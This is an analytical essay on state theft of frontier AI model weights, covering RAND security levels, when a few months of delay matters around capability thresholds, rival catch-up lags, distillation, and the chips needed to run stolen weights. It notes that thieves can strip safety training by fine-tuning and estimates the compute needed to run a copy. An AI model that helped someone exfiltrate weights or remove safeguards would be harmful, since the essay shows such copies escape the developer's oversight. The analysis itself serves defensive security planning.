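# Capability thresholds and the timing of AI model weight theft

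## What stealing a model's weights gives the thief

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Weight theft means copying the weights without the developer's permission. The most serious case is a foreign state stealing the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

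Many security specialists doubt that a company can permanently stop a state from stealing its model weights. Strong defences may only delay the theft. If they delay the theft of a leading model by six months, whether the defender has succeeded or only postponed failure depends first on what the copy gives the thief.

### What a copy is good for

Weights attract thieves because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, including chips, data and long work on algorithms. A study of weight security by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it costs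 less than half a cent per thousand tokens, each about three quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Besides chips, the thief needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the computer combines the weights. RAND regards this as the smaller obstacle. The plan is short enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

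A thief who runs a stolen model escapes the developer's control. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could see the misuse partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Anthropic could not monitor or shut down a stolen copy running in a foreign government's data centre.

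A stolen model keeps some safeguards, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. But in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, says that a thief can remove these safeguards with further training. Researchers have done so many times with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists harmful retraining about ten times better than defences added afterwards. But filtering may also remove useful abilities, and a state with its own specialists could presumably teach the model some of what the developer left out.

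The copy is also permanent, unlike access gained with a stolen key. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key that let METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, use a developer's public model. Over three weeks they ran up about $600,000 of usage, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). The owner of a key can cancel it and end the thief's access, but a developer can't disable stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible because no one can round up every copy and the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. They are writing about published models, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to theft by a state, because there is no hosting company to ask for a deletion and no court that the state would obey. Stolen weights may spread less than published ones, though,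 because a state has reason to keep a valuable model to itself.

### One model, or each new one

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model as it stood that day, but not the developer's next model or the training data, code and staff that will produce it. The thief can train the copy further, or use distillation (training another model on its outputs) to improve their own systems, but from that day their development is separate from the developer's.

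If the value of stolen weights lies in being ahead, they can lose it very quickly. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, announced in the autumn of 2026, as apparently a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, which was then two weeks old. A thief who had copied Argon on the day it was announced would have had Google's second-best model two weeks later.

Nevo's interviewer raised this objection, and Nevo's answer depends on what the thief wants. If countries are competing to have the most capable models, he grants that ageing matters, though he thinks a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. If somebody can use the model "to do something terrible", he says it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later, because the harm is still possible.

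The second half of that reply seems right, but the first half depends heavily on the thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise warns that a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that is the true gap, a Chinese developer who stole today's best American model would gain closer to half a year. A gain of years is plausible for a state with no strong AI industry of its own, or for a rival whose progress depends on help it might lose.

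All of this assumes a single theft, but an intruder who stays inside the developer's network can take each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model during or after training). Checkpoints are often stronger than any model on sale. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, including training, research and internal use, which all come before customers see the product. Carbon was not yet open to users when Google announced it.

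Spies who break into computer networks often keep their access for a long time. The SolarWinds operation began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers reached 18,000 organisations through a software supplier and chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo estimates that they had undetected access for about 14 months. According to RAND, most intrusions of this advanced and persistent kind last for years before anyone discovers them.

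Such an intruder may break in a year before the important model exists and copy it on the day training ends, so we can infer little from the date of the break-in. To delay the theft, a defender has to find and remove the intruder before training ends. Security measures that would have delayed the break-in by six months may not delay the theft at all.

An attacker with lasting access still risks being noticed or blocked each time they copy a checkpoint. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects them to grow, which makes copying them easier to detect or stop than the theft of a short document. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far a developer can exploit the size of the weights. Some wanted hard limits on how fast data can leave any system that holds weights, and thought these limits would be cheap and very effective. Others thought the limits would fail and would also severely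 disrupt ordinary work.

### Why the goal is often delay

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category each should withstand. OC1 covers amateurs and untargeted mass attacks. OC2 covers a professional hacker making a moderate effort, or a capable group with other priorities. OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and the developer's own disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The categories rank operations rather than countries, so the same agency may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND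 says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but defines an SL5 system more weakly, as one for which somebody "could plausibly" make that claim.

No developer could meet SL5 when RAND published its study. Some of the required equipment did not yet exist, and RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security community and, for some measures, years of work. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand attackers with the most resources, and point out that companies lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

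Some organisations have invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. An AI company's weights are harder still to protect because it makes its money by keeping the model online for customers, so it cannot store the weights offline.

This is expert judgement rather than the result of a trial. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the highest, where opinions ranged from SL3 measures already being enough to stop every attacker to no system ever being able to significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The historical record better supports the pessimists, but nobody has published a test of a well-defended AI developer against a state's best effort, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

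If the pessimists are even roughly right, better security mostly delays theft rather than preventing it when the opponent can keep trying. Suppose a state makes one serious attempt every three months and each has a 20 per cent chance of success. On average it succeeds on the fifth attempt, after 15 months. If the developer cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the average rises to 30 months. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from each one, but the general point still holds.

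### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both ended up on the open internet, where the developer and everyone else could see them, but a spy who secretly copied a file would leave no such trace.

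The incidents of 2026 also fell short of theft. In May, attackers probed METR's systems in a sustained attempt to reach frontier models. A separate flaw had exposed unpublished evaluation data at the time, but METR found no evidence that anyone had used it to access non-public material, SC Media reports. In the autumn, testers posing as attackers got into Anthropic's Slack workspace, its internal messaging system, according to Mowshowitz. Internal messages could help someone looking for a company's weights.

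The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier models offers little comfort. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. If such a state stole a model, outsiders would probably see little sign of it. The lack of known thefts does make it unlikely that criminals or hobbyists have stolen frontier models, because they would have sold or posted them.

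### The claim about timing

The claim examined here is that delaying a theft by a few months matters little while models improve smoothly, but matters a great deal if the theft would otherwise come soon after a model crosses a decisive threshold. A decisive threshold is a level of capability at which the model's holder can do something of large strategic consequence, in hacking, war or the economy, that others cannot yet counter.

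One opposing view is that every month of delay matters, regardless of capability thresholds. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". He was speaking of the race in general rather than of stolen weights, but the same reasoning applies to theft, since a single theft could erase a lead that short. The other opposing view is that delay doesn't matter at all. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, but the permanence of copies gives it some support. If a determined state will eventually get the weights and then keep them forever, delay changes only the date of the loss.

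That inference leaves out what may change during the six months. If the software flaws that the stolen model could exploit have been repaired in that time, the thief has the same weights but much less use for them.

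## When a delay of a few months changes the outcome

Delaying a theft costs money and slows research. Hashim's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* cites Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said that keeping states from stealing American weights would take "extreme" measures, which he thought were incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. A company that can sustain such measures only some of the time needs to know which months of delay matter most. Simple arithmetic gives a partial answer. The dates and lags in the calculations below are illustrations, not estimates.

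### Steady improvement

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival, both improve at the same steady pace, and a theft lets the rival catch up completely. The harm is then the number of months the leader spends without its lead, multiplied by the value of a month's lead. Delaying the theft by a month lets the leader keep its lead for one month longer, and this is worth the same whether the delay is from May to June or from November to December.

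That calculation assumes that the leader never regains its lead. After a single theft it may well do so, because the rival has one stolen model and must build the next one itself. If the leader needs a year to recover, it goes without its lead for a year whether the theft happens in June or December, so the delay postpones the loss without reducing it. This is probably the better argument for the view that months matter little while models improve smoothly.

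The value of a month's lead depends on which models a rival could use without stealing any. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that stealing frontier weights adds little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts that gap at about six months and expects it to last. Banerjee makes an exception, which implies a capability threshold, for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. A lagging country that stole a model able to multiply its research pace by five could leapfrog its competitors.

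### A theft soon after a crossing

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which moves with the best model, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A fixed capability is expensive when a developer first reaches it but then becomes cheap, and the hardware required often drops from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip within a couple of years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this trend an "access effect" that lets a growing number of actors reproduce a dangerous model.

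A decisive threshold is a fixed capability in this sense. A serious rival will eventually reach it unaided, so stolen weights matter only for the time they save. The window is the period in which the thief can use the capability before having it anyway, and before defenders can counter it. For a theft at or after the crossing, the moment when the leader's model first reaches the threshold:

> Window = the earlier of (rival's own crossing + absorption lag) and (defences ready), minus (theft + absorption lag)

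A negative result counts as zero. The absorption lag is the time between having the weights and getting the effect that makes them worth stealing. It appears twice in the formula because the rival would also need time to put its own model to use. The formula assumes that the two lags are equal. A rival might need less time with a model it built itself, which would shorten the window.

Suppose the leader crosses the capability threshold at month 0, the rival would cross it unaided at month 6, and defences are ready at month 9. Suppose also that the rival needs one month to put the capability to use once it has it (the absorption lag). If the rival steals the weights at month 0, it can use them from month 1 instead of month 7, so the window is six months. The table gives the window in months for other theft dates and absorption lags.

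| Absorption lag | Theft at month 0 | Theft at month 3 | Theft at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a one-month lag, a three-month delay halves the window and a six-month delay closes it. A longer delay gains nothing more. States have sought delays of this size before. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, set Iran's nuclear programme back by about six months. It adds that delay is worth far less once Iran has the capability. The same holds for delaying a theft of weights after month 6, when the rival has its own model.

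Inside the window, each month of delay removes one month of harm, as under steady improvement. The threshold case differs only if a month of holding a decisive capability matters much more than a month of ordinary lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that even AI matching the best humans at every cognitive task would let its owner dominate everyone else. If it would not, they point out, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers can catch up in time. If their doubt is justified for every candidate threshold, the analysis for steady improvement applies instead. But a capability well short of world domination can still do grave damage for six months, which is enough for the argument about timing to hold.

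The value of a delay also depends on whether harm grows with the length of the window. A state that wants to break into many networks once and leave hidden access behind may need only a few weeks, so cutting its window from six months to three achieves little. Delay helps against such a thief only if it closes the window almost completely. By contrast, a state that would use the capability only in a crisis needs one to occur during the window, and halving the window roughly halves the chance of that.

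### How long absorption takes

The bottom row of the table shows the strongest objection to worrying about a delay of a few months. With a 12-month lag, even a thief who copies the weights on the day of the crossing can't use them until month 12, three months after the defences are ready. In this example, any lag of nine months or more has the same result, while a lag of up to three months makes no difference because it delays the rival's own model as much as the stolen one.

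The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, since armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims nearly the opposite. It says that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the regime that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". The essay argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that argument is stronger if new abilities can be fielded quickly.

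The two views conflict less if they concern different uses. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official interviewed by The Cipher Brief, blames the Pentagon's slow pace on the need for clean data, clear authorities and integration with systems not designed for AI. A hacking unit running a stolen model on its own computers would need much less of that. The same theft could therefore give a temporary advantage in hacking but not on the battlefield, and a single absorption lag for the military as a whole would hide this difference.

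### What closes the window

A developer six months behind the leader may not cross a capability threshold six months after it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that trails by six months but needs 12 to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan takes both figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In the model, catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration, two years of growth in computing power cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7 while the leader stands still.

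If the rival in the worked example needs 12 months instead of six, the defences at month 9 close the window before the rival reaches the threshold on its own. A theft at the crossing then gives the thief eight months in the window, and a theft at month 6 gives two months instead of none. A longer lead therefore makes the weights more valuable to steal, because a single theft can remove more of it. This would apply to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants American policy to secure, which it describes as breathing room for democracies.

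Spying can also help the rival cross the threshold sooner without touching the weights. RAND warns in a separate report that stealing algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient, could save an adversary years of progress. If stolen insights let the rival cross at month 3, the window from a theft of weights at month 0 shrinks from six months to three. The shorter window doesn't make the leader safer, because the formula measures only what the stolen weights add. Even in the original example, the rival has its own working model from month 7 and the defences aren't ready until month 9, a two-month gap that protecting the weights can't remove.

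The window also closes when defences are complete. Toner calls the time available to build them an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability to when it is widely available. Lawfare applies the idea to managed access, in which defenders can use a new model before it spreads. It cautions that frontier AI has so far helped more with finding software flaws than with developing repairs.

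Speeding up defences shortens the window only if they are ready before the rival has its own model. In the worked example, if the weights are stolen when the model crosses the capability threshold, moving the defences from month 9 to month 7 does not shorten the window, but moving them to month 4 cuts it from six months to three.

Defenders also can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of society's protective measures depends on how much time passes between a laboratory telling governments about a capability and malicious actors getting it. A laboratory may cross a capability threshold months before it tells anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing developers and assumes that outsiders see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. In that model, a longer lag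 lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. Theft makes this secrecy more dangerous because a spy inside the company may learn that it has crossed a threshold before the people who have to repair the software do.

The formula closes the window when the rival would have reached the capability anyway, so it fits badly for thresholds where the first to cross gains an advantage that keeps growing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that whoever first automates AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. If that is right, the rival will still be far behind when it crosses that threshold on its own at month 6.

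### When delay makes things worse

Suppose a thief has only one chance to steal the weights and would take them at month −1, a month before the crossing, when the model is still below the threshold. If better security delays the theft by three months, to month 2, the thief instead gets a model above the threshold and, with the original dates, a window of four months. The delay leaves the defender worse off than losing the earlier model would have.

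The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a theft that might have had a different outcome if it had happened two months later. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its developer's algorithmic research. The American government responds by sending military and intelligence staff to help prevent another theft. A month later the developer has Agent-3, which automates coding, and by June Agent-3 is multiplying the pace of research by ten. China never gets Agent-3's weights. If the spies had needed two more months, they might have stolen Agent-3 instead, since no earlier theft would have prompted the government to tighten security.

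But the earlier theft can also help the rival, which can study the stolen model, train it further and use it in research. If this lets the rival cross the threshold itself in month 3 instead of month 6, it can use the capability from month 4 instead of month 7. The early theft then gains the rival three months, compared with four for the later theft, and nearly all the harm done by the delay disappears.

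The argument also holds only if the thief has one chance, because a thief who can return at month 2 gains nothing from being kept out at month −1. Banerjee thinks there might be only one chance, because laboratories would tighten security after a theft, but wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many.

A patient thief might not have struck at month −1. Axelrod and Iliev study an attacker who has a secret tool for breaking into a computer system and may lose it by using it. In one version of their model, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and using the tool halves its chance of still working the next year. The attacker should use the tool at once, however low the stakes, if it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year unused, but should wait for a roll of four or higher if it is certain to last unused. The more the stakes of rare events exceed those of ordinary ones, the longer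 the attacker should wait.

This reasoning comes from work on software flaws, but it also applies to AI models. A thief who expects a model to cross a capability threshold soon, and trusts their access to last, has good reason to wait until it does. A three-month delay after the crossing does real good against that thief. Delay backfires mainly against thieves who don't see the crossing coming, or who fear losing their access and take what they can.

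### A thief who is already inside

An intruder with lasting access doesn't have to guess when to steal the weights. In *AI 2027*, the developer trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, and by then Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. An intruder who can copy each new version gets the model at month 0 and has a six-month window, whether they broke in one month or two years earlier.

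Removing the intruder shortens that window. If the developer expels the intruder just before the crossing, and the intruder needs four months to get back in, the window falls from six months to two. For this kind of thief, only the time spent locked out after the crossing counts. A developer who expels the intruder a year earlier gains no protection at the crossing if the intruder gets back in after four months.

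### Smooth progress can still be fast

Steady improvement can be fast. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. A capability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year.

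If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a leader whose model can complete a ten-hour task is six months ahead of a rival whose model manages about three and a half hours. A year later, the leader's model can complete an 80-hour task and the rival's a 28-hour one. The lead is still six months and the ratio still 2.8, but the difference has grown from about six hours to about 52. If harm depends on the ratio, a month of delay matters equally in both years. If it depends on the absolute difference, later months matter far more, even though no model has crossed a threshold. Task length is also only a proxy for danger, since a model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous.

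Faster AI progress helps the defender in one respect, because a stolen copy becomes outdated sooner. Six months after a single theft, the leader could be defending its networks with a model 2.8 times as capable, by this measure, as the thief's unimproved copy. Toner thinks newer models can help defend against older ones to some extent in some cases, but doesn't think they make other preparations unnecessary. A hospital that hasn't installed the patch, for example, remains vulnerable even if the leader has a newer model.

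### When nobody knows the date

The analysis so far has assumed that the date of the crossing is known. In practice, forecasts are rough, and a developer may learn that a model has crossed the threshold only when testers find out what it can do. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to fall in any month from month 0 to month 11. As before, the rival follows six months after the leader, absorption takes one month, and defences are ready nine months after the crossing. A thief takes the weights once and doesn't improve them. The table compares the average window, in months, with the window if everyone knew the crossing would come at month 6.

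| Month of theft | Crossing known to be at month 6 | Crossing equally likely in months 0 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 |

With a known crossing date, the window jumps from zero to six months at the crossing, and delaying a theft from month 6 to month 9 halves it. When the date is unknown, the average window rises gradually, and the same delay doesn't change it because two effects cancel out. Waiting shortens the window if the crossing has already happened, but otherwise makes the thief more likely to get a model above the threshold. For a defender, an unknown date is close to steady improvement, where no month stands out and delaying a single theft may only postpone the loss.

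The average window length can mislead a government that fears the worst outcome. In each case the thief gets either no window or one lasting between one and six months, and a six-month window is just as harmful when the average is low.

The date when the rival would cross the threshold unaided is also uncertain. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress toward frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models outsiders can't see, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. In the original example, the leader crosses at month 0 and a theft at month 6 gains nothing. If the rival is instead equally likely to cross unaided at month 3, 6 or 9, the same theft has a one-in-three chance of giving the thief a two-month window,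 so the defender can no longer be sure when protecting the weights stops being worthwhile.

An intruder who keeps access for the whole year will have the leader's model when it crosses the threshold, whichever month that happens, and so gets the full six-month window. If the developer permanently removes the intruder after three months, there is a three-in-four chance that the removal comes before the crossing. Each further month of access lowers that chance by about eight percentage points.

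## How soon stolen weights can be used, and how soon rivals catch up without them

The worked examples gave the rival a catch-up lag of six months, the time it would need to reach the same capability without stealing the weights. That is close to researchers' estimates, which range from about four to ten months. Nobody has measured the absorption lag for a stolen frontier model, because no state is publicly known to have stolen one. That lag has to be estimated from what a thief would need.

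### How far behind the rivals are

Open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The average gap was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score per model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better.

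The estimated gap depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If catching up instead requires a higher score outright, the same data give a gap of six months.

The earlier estimate of six and a half months for China is close to the long-run average. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the gap at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by May.

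CAISI uses a method from the scoring of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is the logistic function of θ − δ, which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then compares trend lines for the best American and Chinese models over time. These lines move apart, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The article also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

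The disagreement over a few months matters. In the worked example, the absorption lag is one month and defences are ready at month 9. A theft at the threshold crossing then gives the thief a four-month window if the catch-up lag is four months, and an eight-month window if the lag is eight months or longer.

### Why the measured lag may be wrong

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from tests it had chosen in advance, some of them never published. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The paper suggests that the gap on real work is even larger, because private tests also resemble the tasks developers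 train on.

Other errors can instead make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Outside companies often host these models for private tests, and small faults in the companies' set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

Rivals also lag much further behind in some skills than in others. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics competition, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. A decisive threshold concerns one capability, so the relevant lag could be much shorter or longer than the average. In hacking, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

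A further problem with using any of these figures to predict a window is that they cover only capabilities that rivals have already matched. *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 matched them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The lag is still growing for capabilities that no open-weight model has matched, and the length of a window depends on how long rivals will take to reach the newest of these.

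The measured gap also moves in jumps because models arrive in discrete releases, so scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Its weights had not changed, but American companies had released new models.

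These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test, but a thief inside the developer's network may take a stronger, unreleased checkpoint. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public ones, and the rival has released its best model, a measured lag of six months means the rival is actually about nine months behind.

### Catching up by distillation

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. Distillation seems to account for much of the difference between that estimate and the actual gap.

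CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a developer can target particular skills by choosing the questions. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fudan University memo, 2026). 80,000 Hours cites an Anthropic figure of over 151 million messages in three months for Alibaba alone. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, jointly warned that companies based in China were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).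 China denies the accusation.

A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got several Chinese models to talk about their origins, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up such answers from AI-written text on the internet.

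The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling the number of chips would (cited by 80,000 Hours). Half of 13 months is six and a half months, which matches the measured lag for Chinese models, though the match may be partly coincidence. In written testimony to a congressional committee, however, Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese laboratories have achieved.

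If distillation does halve the lag, it also makes stolen weights less valuable, because the rival will soon have much of the capability anyway. But distillation produces a poorer copy than theft does, because the rival gets only the skills that it asks about and that the developer lets customers use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 is much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at most other tasks.

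Distillation also can't start until a rival has access to the model, whereas a thief can take the weights before release. If a developer restricts a model that crosses a threshold to internal use or a few trusted customers, the rival has few or no answers to train on. Most lags measured so far are for models that anyone could pay to use, so they may understate how long a rival would need to match a model that its developer withholds because it is dangerous.

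### What could lengthen the lag

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the gap between American and Chinese models will grow to as much as nine months. The American government has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. American developers are also getting better at blocking distillation, partly by hiding the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In Artificial Analysis's latest ranking, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although the company had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese models' standing.

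Efforts to lengthen rivals' lag can backfire. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) warns that some efforts to stop distillation could draw resources away from countering other important threats, and she lists network intrusions and insiders among the other ways Chinese companies can get American technology. A developer that blocked distillation at the expense of guarding its weights would make them more valuable to a thief and easier to steal.

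Chinese companies have also begun to hold back weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold its most advanced models from download when it can't show a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek will no longer treat approval to offer a model through its website as approval to publish the weights. It has not said that it will withhold any particular model. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba has gone further and released its newest flagship without the weights. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and may restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models.

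These changes lengthen the lag for anyone who depends on open-weight models, such as criminal groups and states without a strong AI industry. They do little to slow the Chinese government, which can presumably get a model from a Chinese company whether or not the public can. The lag of open-weight models has so far been a reasonable guide to China's lag because Chinese companies published most of their best work, but it will be a worse guide if they stop.

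### Chips to run the copy

The number of chips a thief needs depends mainly on the model's size, which leading developers don't disclose. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Nvidia's H200, a chip common in AI data centres, holds 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them could barely fit the model, with 128 gigabytes left for intermediate results. Two servers would leave ample room. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed for the weights, but this usually lowers the quality of the output somewhat.

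One running copy is of limited use to a state, which would want many tasks done at once. Suppose two servers with a combined 16 chips produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each task uses 50. The 16 chips can then work on 40 tasks at a time, so 1,000 simultaneous tasks need 400 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, those chips cost about $29,000 a day.

The memory figures are simple arithmetic, but the speed is a guess that could be several times too high or too low. At that speed, a million tokens would cost $6.67. CAISI lists DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro as $3.48 per million output tokens, so the guessed speed is probably too low, unless DeepSeek sells at a loss. A model with five trillion weights would need at least five times the memory.

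Chinese companies already have chips in these numbers. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. With eight chips each, those servers could work on 6,000 tasks at once under the same assumptions. A state might hesitate to put stolen weights in a foreign data centre, where the owner or another government could notice them, but it could also run them on chips at home. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, though American officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia ones. Huawei's chips are also in short supply, because China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips require.

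A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to delay a thief who wants a few thousand tasks done at once. Chip supply matters much more for economy-wide uses, where a million simultaneous tasks would take 400,000 chips, and for AI research, which also needs chips for experiments.

### Software and staff

The thief also needs software that spreads the model across many chips and keeps them busy. CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro gives some idea of how long it takes to set this up when everything goes well. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026, and by 1 May CAISI had got it running on rented chips, tested it and published the results.

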